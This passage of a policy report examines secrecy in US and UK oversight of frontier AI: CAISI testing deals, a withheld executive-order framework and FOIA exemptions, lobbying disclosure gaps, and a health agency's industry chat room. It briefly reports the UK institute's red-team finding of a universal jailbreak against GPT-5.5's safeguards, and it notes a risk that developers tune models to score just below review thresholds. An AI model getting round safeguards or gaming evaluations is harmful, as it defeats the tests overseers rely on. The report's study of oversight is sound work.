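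In May 2026 the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The companies would regularly give testers models before release, some with weakened or missing safeguards, to measure what a model can do when it does not refuse (JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*).

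Within weeks, the White House showed that it controlled publication. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June report in the Wall Street Journal that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order. In August, members of Congress began asking about the pause. By November the centre had been renamed CAISSI to fit the president's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reports that, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press, the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer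 to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, since it has little of either. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets, and it has no permanent director.

A general pause differs from a developer's veto over individual reports because, while officials block every report, a missing one is no evidence about any particular model. That would change if the White House began to release some reviews and not others.

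### A voluntary framework and a ninety-minute deadline

President Trump signed the executive order on June 2, 2026. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a nonprofit watchdog's later lawsuit over the order's secrecy, says the president gave agencies 60 days to finish two tasks. The first was to create a classified process for deciding when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The second was to create a voluntary framework, which the president did not designate as classified. Developers who joined would let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to anyone else. The framework would also provide for "trusted partners", organisations that get the model before the general public.

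The administration had considered a 90-day review, according to the legal news site Mondaq, and the final order expressly creates no licence requirement. Mondaq said participation might still prove nearly mandatory, because a company that stayed out would risk harm to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

Ten days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never before used this export power to control access to an AI model. The government first restored Mythos 5 only to trusted partners, without saying who they were or how it had chosen them. It lifted all the controls on June 30.

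OpenAI, which was then preparing GPT-5.6, limited the model's initial release at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Protect Democracy alleges that in late June OpenAI privately agreed to distribute its most advanced models only to partners the government had vetted. It makes the allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove. The public can read METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, despite OpenAI's veto, but has not seen the terms OpenAI and the government agreed or the officials' reasons.

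On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete and acknowledged that it was unclassified, but said the government had no duty to broadcast it. The next day, White House staff went over it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). People briefed at the meetings told Axios that a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but that nobody had clearly defined "state of the art" (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework excluded models that anyone can download. The White House would test the rest for hacking ability, according to Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad They Won’t Show You* (2026).

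A company that reads a rule in a private meeting can ask for changes during it. Outsiders have neither the companies' requests nor the final text, so they cannot tell whether the companies wanted changes or got any.

### The White House accord

On September 29 the administration added a second voluntary scheme, this one public. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, although the company had a testing agreement with CAISI. The accord is not legally enforceable, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes Trump calling it "morally binding".

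The companies promised four layers of control. They will monitor their models, have both an internal team and an external auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and put an independent board committee in charge of all of it. The external evaluator reports to the committee, and none of the layers includes a report to the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government appointed no common auditor and set no common testing method, so each company picks its own evaluator and the two decide what to examine.

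At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by January 31, 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). These dates make the pledge easier to check, since people can ask why a signatory has named no auditor by January. But a company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on terms like those of OpenAI's older contracts, with full approval over publication. The mere fact that a company has an auditor is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than METR's work at Anthropic, where METR is known to have the right to publish.

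### Sixty withheld pages

Protect Democracy sent freedom-of-information requests to four agencies on August 7. It asked for the framework's text, the terms and names of participants, and the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws. It wanted a fast answer because each new model would otherwise be reviewed under rules that outsiders could not see. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it lacked the staff to answer within 20 days. Protect Democracy sued on September 1.

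Two weeks later, the White House science office sent the first documents, 132 pages that were almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration still declined to produce the key documents.

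The refusal, dated October 30, came with an index that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it.

| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1 (classified information), 3 (secrecy under another law), 5 (internal deliberation and legal or presidential advice) |
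| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

The index shows that the framework is only seven pages long and that officials were still clearing partners in mid-September, well after the dispute over Anthropic's models had ended. It also shows that the only record the government offered on its legal authority is a draft that predates the order. The index lists nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, which could mean that no written terms exist or that the search missed them.

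Public reports show no court ruling on these exemptions by early December. The full refusal came 84 days after the request, which is quick by current standards. At the Department of Education, even simple requests took an average of 171 days in 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. Most requesters cannot afford to sue for a faster response.

The exemptions do not apply to Congress, where Democrats will take control in January. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Democrats have already accused the administration of deferring too much to technology companies. A committee could demand the seven pages without waiting for the judge, though the White House might resist by claiming executive privilege.

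### How the exemptions would apply to a testing agreement

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from somebody else. The Supreme Court defined "confidential" in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps. Since 1974, lower courts had usually required agencies to show that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Court rejected that requirement and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is essential.

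As a result, the more consistently a company keeps information secret, the easier that secrecy is to defend. A developer that never discloses its testing terms, and gets an official to promise confidentiality, already meets most of the test. Congress had added a limit in 2016, too late to affect the newspaper's request. To withhold information, an agency must now also reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects.

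Since then, OpenAI and Apollo have published who may redact what, and Anthropic has announced METR's rights, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could easily argue that it customarily hides such terms. OpenAI could still point out that its standard contracts make the agreement itself confidential.

The names of trusted partners are harder to decide on. The government argues that it took them from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. But clearing a partner is a government decision, not information that a company submitted. In a 2023 case about suppliers of execution drugs, the federal appeals court in Washington also held that a firm's name does not become "commercial" just because the firm could lose business if it were named publicly.

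Exemption 5 protects internal papers that the government could withhold from an opponent in court. To let officials be frank with each other, it covers legal advice and the drafts and recommendations they exchange before a decision. It does not let an agency hide a final policy that it is applying. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that letters from outside parties arguing for their own interests do not count as internal papers.

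If the framework is final, as the official implied on August 3, it fits this exemption badly. The White House also showed the framework to the companies it would affect. The government can reply that the document keeps changing, a reason given by people familiar with it in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

The exemption also covers presidential communications, a privilege that can protect final documents. The administration has used it broadly, refusing in November 2026 to release the attorney general's memo on accepting a jet from Qatar. A White House official called this standard procedure for advice from cabinet members (Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026)). A rulebook for companies, unlike a draft order with lawyers' comments, does not resemble such advice. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential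 directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it far beyond the president's close advisers.

Exemption 1 may be the government's best argument, because judges usually defer to officials on national security. But it applies only to properly classified information, and in August an official described the framework as unclassified. Either somebody classified it later, parts of it were classified all along, or the official was wrong. For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields information about digital threats that companies share. The CNA article *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported in November that the law would expire in December. Its expiry would probably not make these files public, because the law would still protect information companies shared before then.

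A request for a CAISI testing agreement would raise the same questions about each clause. The assessments below are estimates because no court has decided such a case.

| Part of the agreement or file | Likely exemption | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Parties, date and length of access | 4 | Weak, especially if the department has announced the agreement |
| Who may approve, delay or redact a report | 4 | Doubtful, because developers have published similar terms |
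| Technical description of an unreleased model | 4 | Strong, because competitors could use it |
| Test questions and danger thresholds | 1 | Strong if officials properly classified them |
| Officials' emails about whether to sign | 5 | Strong, unless they also sent them to the company |
| CAISI's final test results | 1 or 4 | Mixed, because the government produced the results but may have used company secrets to do so |

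The law also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The cyber director's office said it could not separate anything in 60 pages. That claim is plausible for a list of names but hard to believe for a whole framework, part of which the president had already outlined in a public order.

### What security requires

Some of this secrecy is useful. If officials published the level of hacking ability that triggers a review, a developer could tune a model to score just below it. Foreign governments would also learn which abilities American testers can detect. Attackers would learn from a published list of trusted partners which organisations hold models that the government considers too dangerous for general release.

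Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, accepted part of this argument. He told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. Protect Democracy makes the same distinction. It told the court that it wanted only the unclassified text, terms, participants and criteria for access, not classified benchmarks or thresholds.

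That distinction is sound for most of the framework. Knowing how a company applies for review, who decides, and whether it can appeal would not help anyone attack a computer network. Secrecy can even defeat the framework's purpose, because companies that have not seen it may not volunteer for review. Industry sources raised this concern in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the secrecy also leaves US allies guessing.

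Security and accountability conflict most over the partners' names. An attacker could use them, but without them nobody can check whether the government gave early access to its friends. Officials could publish the selection criteria, the number of partners and their industries, and let a congressional committee see the names. This would be a large improvement on 46 blank pages, though it would not satisfy someone who suspects favouritism towards one firm.

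### What Britain publishes

Britain has published agreements with two of the same companies on its government website. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and one with OpenAI that July. Both are short and not legally binding. Each covers cooperation with the AI Security Institute, the British counterpart of CAISI, as well as plans to use the company's products in public services. OpenAI's memorandum also mentions investment in British infrastructure. The public can therefore see a conflict of interest, since the department in charge of the testers also hopes to be the companies' customer and to attract their investment.

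The memoranda leave unclear who decides whether to publish a test result. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff answer to a minister and have no independent legal right to publish. In 2024 the institute said it would publish selected results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or national security information. When it publishes nothing about a model, outsiders cannot tell whether the testers, the minister or the developer made that choice. They have a slightly better case for disclosure under British freedom-of-information law than under Exemption 4, because they can argue that the public interest outweighs harm to a company's commercial interests.

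The institute has become more willing to name the models it tests. In May 2024 it reported results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple, so readers learned what leading models could do but not whether the results applied to a product they used. Later that year it named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in joint reports with its American counterpart.

In April 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it the most capable model yet on individual hacking tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute also tested the safeguards meant to keep those abilities from ordinary users. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards for any forbidden request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. The institute could not properly test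 the final version, and OpenAI released the model.

The institute's results support the conclusions that GPT-5.5 was good at hacking and that an earlier version of its safeguards failed. The public had only OpenAI's word that the released safeguards worked. Readers know this because it became public that the institute could not verify the final version. If the report had given only the jailbreak and OpenAI's fix, the problem would have looked solved. The institute had no power to delay the launch until it could finish testing, and OpenAI had no obligation to wait.

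## Contacts with the US federal government: quarterly lobbying reports and an unannounced chat room

The White House has refused to release its messages to AI companies about who could have early access to new models. The companies must disclose some of their side, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires a company that employs lobbyists to file a quarterly report that anyone can read online. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports list their spending, the subjects they raised and the names of their lobbyists, but not which officials the lobbyists spoke to, when, or what the company wanted.

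Many conversations also fall entirely outside the act. In October 2026 the nonprofit newsroom KFF Health News described a chat room in which federal health officials had been talking to technology companies for over a year. Officials had used it to invite AI developers to a meeting that never appeared on the public calendar. Another law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, opens some such discussions to the public, but the officials said it did not apply.

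### Who counts as a lobbyist

The act defines lobbying more narrowly than everyday speech does. According to the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, a lobbyist is someone whom a client pays for work that includes more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Time spent on research and planning to prepare for a contact counts towards the 20%.

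The same person must meet both conditions. The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) gives the example of two lawyers at a firm who work for one client. One speaks to officials but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying, while the other spends 25% but speaks to no officials. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client, however much it earns from the work. A company with its own lobbyist must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. For an outside firm, the threshold is $3,500 in lobbying income from a single client.

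The act also covers contacts with only some officials: members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, the heads of departments and other top officials, generals and admirals, and political appointees in policy-making jobs. It leaves out most career civil servants, even senior ones. A developer that asked a career scientist at CAISI to keep a model for two weeks instead of four would be lobbying in the ordinary sense, but the act would count the request only if it went to a covered official, such as the secretary of commerce.

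Companies have had trouble working out who is covered. The law firm Wiley explains in *OPM's New PLUM Website Facilitates LDA Reporting* that the government's directory of appointees came out only once every four years, so the 2024 edition lists President Biden's staff. A new website with current names has made this easier, but a new category of government job may make it harder again. The Office of Government Ethics (2026) describes these jobs in almost the same words the act uses for policy-making posts, but the 2025 guidance, which predates the category, applies those words only to an older class of political appointees.

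Nineteen kinds of communication are exempt. Some, such as testimony to Congress and comments in a public proceeding, are already on record. Others, such as a request for a meeting, a written answer to an official's specific question, and anything an agency compels a company to tell it, may leave no public record. A company also need not report a contact if doing so would reveal information the law forbids it to disclose. That exemption could cover talks about the classified process for choosing covered frontier models.

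### One quarterly report, line by line

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June covers the weeks when the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw two models. Anthony Cimino, a company lobbyist, signed the report on July 20, the last day allowed. A conversation on April 1 could therefore go undisclosed for 110 days, long enough for officials to write and sign an executive order.

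| Field | What Anthropic reported | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1.97 million | How much went on any one bill or agency |
| Subjects | On the longest list, 25 entries: nine broad topics, an export-control rule, the federal budget and 14 bills | Whether Anthropic supported or opposed each one, or what it wanted to change |
| Bodies contacted | The House, the Senate, the White House Office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury | The official, the date and the number of conversations |
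| Lobbyists | Seven employees | Who spoke to whom, and which other employees took part |

Anthropic divided the report into seven issue areas, and the narrow ones are the most useful. Under consumer safety, it listed two bills on children and AI, both chambers of Congress, and two lobbyists, Cimino and Leah Graham. This makes it reasonably clear who lobbied on child safety and where. Under the computer industry, it listed all 25 subjects, all five bodies and all seven lobbyists. The report does not show which subjects the lobbyists raised with which bodies, and there are 125 possible pairings.

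The descriptions of the bills are vague as well. Anthropic described its interest in the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act as "matters related to Artificial Intelligence", which is already clear from the title. The Clerk of the House advises that a bill number is not enough and that the public should be able to understand the specific issue from the report alone. That advice is not legally binding, and the form has no field for a company's position.

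Comparing reports can reveal more than reading one. The Senate's copy of Anthropic's first-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists Congress and the White House but not the Commerce Department or the Treasury, which both appear in the second quarter. Anthropic's lobbyists may have gone to the Commerce Department in June to get the company's models back. They could equally have gone in April to talk about chips, since the company had already listed export controls as a subject in the first quarter. The second-quarter report doesn't give the date of the contact, which would settle the question.

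The first-quarter report also lists the previous government jobs of three new lobbyists. Benjamin Merkel was the president's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, Justin Maturo was a congressman's deputy chief of staff until January 2026, and Cimino worked for a congressional finance committee until 2012. These jobs matter because former officials often know the people they lobby. A company has to list them only once, so the second-quarter report leaves them out.

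Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The act has no special record-keeping rules, and the spending figure is a good-faith estimate. The congressional offices that collect the reports can ask for corrections, but only the US attorney's office in Washington can enforce the law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examines compliance and published its latest findings in *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026). An auditor can compare a report with a lobbyist's papers, but has much less evidence to check if a company never reported the contact.

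### How a chief executive's meeting can escape the record

The guidance describes a defence contractor's chief executive who flies to Washington to discuss a contract with a senior Pentagon official. The executive spends less than 20% of the quarter on lobbying and so is not a lobbyist. The company must include the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary in its lobbying expenses, but it doesn't have to name the executive. The report's issue pages cover only what lobbyists did, so the Pentagon might not appear there if no lobbyist contacted it that quarter.

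An executive can do a lot of lobbying and stay below the 20% threshold. A chief executive who works 60 hours a week, or 780 hours a quarter, could spend 155 of those hours on lobbying without becoming a lobbyist. That is enough for ten one-hour meetings with 14 hours of travel and preparation for each.

On June 3, 2026, the day after President Trump signed his order on frontier models, Sam Altman had meetings on Capitol Hill. The public knows about the visit because a press photographer took his picture in a Senate office building afterward. If Altman lobbied anyone that day, OpenAI had to include the cost in its total of $1.2 million for the quarter. It had to name Altman only if he met the 20% test, and it did not have to name the senators.

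Some threshold is reasonable, because without one a shop owner who wrote to two members of Congress about a tax might have to register as a lobbyist. But the time test works better for professional lobbyists than for executives, because a chief executive can make a company's most important request in a single phone call. A rule that also covered senior executives of large companies would close most of this gap without affecting the shop owner.

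### What the spending totals measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have both set lobbying spending records in every quarter of 2026 so far. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) covers the first quarter, Quartz (2026) the second, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) the third.

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
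|---|---|---|
| January to March | $1.56 million | $1.02 million |
| April to June | $1.97 million | $1.20 million |
| July to September | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |
| Nine months | $5.64 million | $3.75 million |

Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025. Meta still spends far more than Anthropic or OpenAI. Axios put Meta's spending at $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, and a later Axios article, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), put it at $5.99 million in the second. Over those six months, Meta spent nearly four times as much as Anthropic and nearly six times as much as OpenAI. But Meta also lobbied on children's safety, privacy and energy, and companies don't have to divide their spending by subject, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of it concerned AI.

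Even total spending is hard to calculate. The watchdog group POGO reported in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter. Their own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia's use of tax-law definitions, which include lobbying of state governments and campaigns aimed at the public but cover fewer federal officials. This makes Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the others, but it can't explain why the three companies' figures add up to less than POGO's total. POGO may have counted some money twice, because a company's total already includes what it pays to outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same fees separately.

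Other spending does not appear in the register. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence AI company that works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate on its messaging. Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fees are not public. OpenAI and Anthropic also belong to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. Under the act, the coalition is the client and has to name a member only if that member both pays more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and helps to direct it.

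Even complete totals would not measure influence. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in each of the first three quarters of 2026. It also fought the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and then lost permission to offer two of them. The spending may have prevented something worse, but more likely a company hires lobbyists because it is in trouble. Higher spending can therefore be a sign of weak influence as well as strong influence.

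The totals also combine opposite requests, since some AI companies favour more oversight than others, as POGO acknowledges. In *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026), the Brazilian magazine Exame recommends comparing the reports with companies' public positions and with documents from the debate over each bill.

According to Infobae, OpenAI's third-quarter lobbying report lists discussions of cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models, frameworks for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors who share information. At the time, OpenAI was negotiating with outside evaluators over what they could see and publish. Its lobbyists could have asked the government to require such evaluations, leave them voluntary, or let OpenAI choose the evaluator, and the report would have read the same.

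### Counting lobbyists instead

Public Citizen, a consumer group, tried to measure lobbying by counting the people who do it. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House lobbying reports from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms. They counted a lobbyist once for each year in which at least one of that person's reports matched. In 2025 they found 3,570 people, 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 in 2022. About 90% of the 2025 group had reports that mentioned AI by name.

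This method counts a hospital's lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year the same as an Anthropic lobbyist who worked on little else. It also misses people who lobbied for data centres but wrote only "energy infrastructure", as Tanglis and O'Grady point out. The increase is too large for either problem to explain, although some of it probably reflects old subjects that now involve AI. The figure of 3,570 does not mean that AI companies employ nearly that many lobbyists. Fortune (2026) counted 307 for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together in the first quarter of 2026.

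Public Citizen's second measure is a better indication of whom officials hear from. Tanglis and O'Grady counted every pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so a lobbyist with five clients counted five times. They found 6,110 pairings in 2025, and in 82% of them the client was a corporation or a corporate trade group. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91. These figures are good evidence of unequal access, but they don't show whether the companies agreed with each other.

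### The health officials' chat room

None of these measures would have revealed the chat room. Amanda Seitz, Maia Rosenfeld and Darius Tahir of KFF Health News described it in an investigation published in The Gilmer Mirror as *AI, Tech Leaders Are Lobbying Trump Health Officials* (2026) and on the CBS News website. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the largest public health insurance programmes in the United States, opened a workspace on the messaging service Slack in August 2025. Amy Gleason, who had been acting head of the Department of Government Efficiency, welcomed the first members.

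The workspace grew to 1,700 members, including representatives of Palantir, a data company; Oura, which makes health-tracking rings; and 8VC, an investment firm associated with the health secretary's son. Only a handful were doctors, patient advocates or hospital representatives. CMS officials had talked about the workspace at industry conferences, but the agency had not announced it through its regulatory channels. People in the industry could therefore hear of it more easily than a patients' group that followed official notices.

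In February 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates some health apps as medical devices, held a listening session on chatbots for patients. A CMS adviser, Morgan Taylor, posted the invitation in the workspace and called the session a chance to "help FDA shape future guidance". Officials invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Apple and Google, among others, and at least 35 industry organisations sent representatives. The FDA asked the companies in advance to explain their products and how they obtained patients' medical information. It did not invite the public or list the session on its public calendar or in its regulatory notices.

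On a video call that month, Jacob Shiff of CMS told industry representatives that he hoped the agency's work would be a "sales engine" for health apps. In April, CMS officials said a new Medicare website listing such apps would bring the apps users, because patients would trust what they found there. A company in these conversations could learn before its competitors outside the workspace what the government planned to promote and pay for.

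The reporters worked from thousands of Slack messages, as well as transcripts and recordings of meetings. The workspace has 1,700 members, so many people could have been sources. At least one recording did not have to be leaked, because anyone with a Google Drive link could watch it. Someone made it private the day after KFF Health News asked about the comments in it. The public can also request an agency's messages under freedom-of-information law, subject to the usual exemptions, but people first have to know that the workspace exists.

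Anthropic's lobbying report for that quarter would not have helped, because it named only Congress and the White House as bodies the company had contacted. Its subjects did include AI in health care and budget matters related to the FDA. The FDA's absence from the bodies contacted does not show that Anthropic broke the law. The company may have declined the invitation or sent an engineer who did not count as a lobbyist. The FDA staff in the room may have been career employees, or the company may have given only factual answers to officials' questions.

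Sponsorship gave the companies another route to health officials. The week before the investigation appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic helped sponsor a summit organised by allies of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. KSAT's *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (2026) reports that sponsors paid up to $300,000 and that many got places on panels with senior officials. It does not give the amount either AI company paid. Registered lobbyists and their employers must report payments for events that honour an official, but it is unclear whether a summit with officials on its panels counts as one.

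### Whether the law required an open meeting

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to control the outside groups that advise federal agencies. An agency that sets up an advisory committee must give it a charter, balance its membership, announce its meetings in advance and normally let the public attend. It must also keep minutes and make the committee's papers available. Joseph Daval, a former FDA lawyer now at Harvard Medical School, told KFF Health News that Congress acted partly out of concern that interest groups would capture agencies' decisions.

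In a 1993 case about President Clinton's health care task force, the federal appeals court in Washington considered when meetings with outsiders create a committee. It looked for an organised structure, a fairly fixed membership and a specific purpose, and asked whether officials wanted advice from the group as a whole or from its members as individuals. Federal regulations exempt meetings where officials only collect individual opinions or exchange facts. The table applies these tests to the workspace and the February session.

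| Test | Evidence for a committee | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Did an agency establish the group? | CMS opened the workspace, and its code of conduct refers to a technology working group | Little |
| Did it have a structure, fixed members and a specific purpose? | A code of conduct, channels for different topics, and a series of calls | Membership grew to 1,700 people, and the subjects ranged widely |
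| Did officials seek the group's collective advice? | Taylor's invitation to help shape FDA guidance; Daval's view that members were building consensus | The code of conduct rules out seeking advice; a listening session can consist of separate companies' views |

The officials say they were running a technical project. In a statement to KFF Health News, Gleason called the wider programme "an open, voluntary technical collaboration". She had told Fierce Healthcare at an industry conference that CMS was a convener that helps private companies share data. The code of conduct states that the group is not an advisory committee and that officials would not use it to obtain advice or recommendations. CMS declined to answer questions about whether the workspace was legal, and the FDA did not respond.

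Much of this defence is believable. Companies that want their software to exchange medical records have to agree on formats, and a chat room is a practical place for engineers to do it. The FDA also has good reason to learn how chatbots work before it writes rules for them. It normally publishes draft guidance for comment, so doctors and patients should get a chance to object, but only after the companies have influenced the draft.

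The code's disclaimer is weaker evidence, because an agency cannot avoid the law just by declaring that it does not apply. The disclaimer is also hard to reconcile with Taylor's message, since a company that helps shape guidance is giving advice. Daval thought the workspace resembled a committee in some ways, because members discussed proposals with each other and moved towards shared preferences, but he did not say it definitely was one.

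On the published evidence, the workspace as a whole probably fails the test of fixed membership, because its 1,700 users come and go. The February session probably falls under the exemption for individual opinions, unless the companies agreed on joint recommendations there. The strongest case for applying the act would be a smaller working group that met repeatedly and sent CMS a common proposal. Anyone bringing that case would need the messages and transcripts to show that such a group existed.

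Officials could have been more open without giving up the technical work. Even a formal advisory committee can close part of a meeting to protect trade secrets, as long as the agency announces the meeting and gives its reason. The FDA could have done the same voluntarily in February by publishing the date, participants and questions while keeping unreleased products confidential. A patients' group could then have asked for its own session before the agency began drafting.

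The Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts what people say as participants in a formal advisory committee. If the workspace was not such a committee, as the officials' defence holds, the exemption does not apply, and a company that used the workspace to press a senior official for looser rules may have made a lobbying contact. The public would still learn little about it. Product managers and engineers seldom spend 20% of their time on lobbying, so their employers would not have to list them, and even if a registered lobbyist sent the message, the next quarterly report would show only the agency's name.

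## Ministers' meetings with AI companies in Britain

British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings that name the minister, the date and the organisation, and similar lists for the most senior civil servants. In Washington, a company's lobbying report names the agencies it contacted but not the officials. Britain also has a statutory register of consultant lobbyists, the firms and people who lobby for paying clients. The register does not cover companies' own staff, so no entry was required when the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic each met the technology secretary on February 10, 2025.

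### What departments must publish

The Ministerial Code, the government's rules of conduct for ministers, requires departments to publish a list of ministers' meetings with outside organisations every quarter. The Cabinet Office's *Ministers' overseas travel and meetings* (2025) sets out four fields: the minister, the date, the organisation and the purpose. Departments have three months after each quarter ends to publish the list, so a meeting on January 1 can stay off the public record until June 30. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy, has recently kept close to these deadlines. In DSIT's *Ministerial gifts, hospitality, travel and meetings with external organisations*, the list for the first quarter of 2026 is dated July 3, three days late.

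Video calls count as meetings, and so do phone calls that replace a formal meeting. The stated purpose should give the main topic and the policy affected. The Cabinet Office discourages phrases such as "introductory meeting", but departments still use them. DSIT (2025) gave "Introductory meeting" as the whole purpose of a conversation between the technology secretary and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal. DSIT also described two meetings with Birmingham University as "Catch up" in a list of senior officials' meetings for April to June 2025.

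Some exclusions could matter a lot for AI companies. Departments leave out a meeting if an exemption in freedom-of-information law would apply to it, for example to protect commercial interests or policy still in development. They should first consider whether careful wording would allow an entry. They also leave out meetings about services they are already buying. If an AI developer sells software to a department, the department does not list meetings about that contract, but it should list a wider discussion with the company about AI policy.

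### Officials, advisers and messages

The rules are much looser below the rank of minister. The table combines the Cabinet Office's rules with those in the *Senior Officials Transparency Guidance* (2024) and the *Special Advisers Transparency Guidance* (2024). Permanent secretaries and directors general are the two highest ranks in a department's civil service, and special advisers are political appointees who work for ministers.

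| Person a company contacts | Meetings that departments publish |
|---|---|
| Minister | Official meetings with outside organisations |
| Permanent secretary or director general | Meetings with outside organisations |
| Director | Only those of finance directors, commercial directors and directors responsible for a major government project |
| More junior official | None |
| Special adviser | Only those with senior media figures |

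A company can therefore discuss a policy with the director who is drafting it, or with that director's staff, and leave no entry.

Special advisers are probably the most serious omission, because ministers listen to them. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) cites a Guardian report from May 2026 that Varun Chandra, who advised Prime Minister Keir Starmer on business, had held 16 undisclosed meetings with large American technology companies. Companies clearly think advisers are worth courting. *Levelling the playing field* (2025), a study of six departments by the anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption, found that special advisers received 68% of the hospitality connected with events. The public can see who provided this hospitality, but has no such record of who meets advisers in their offices.

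Ministers also don't have to report WhatsApp messages, emails or impromptu phone calls. Transparency International UK gives the example of Palantir, which used WhatsApp to lobby a health minister, Zubir Ahmed, to consider its software for family doctors' patient records. The public learned of the exchange only because a campaign group made a freedom-of-information request.

### The register of consultant lobbyists

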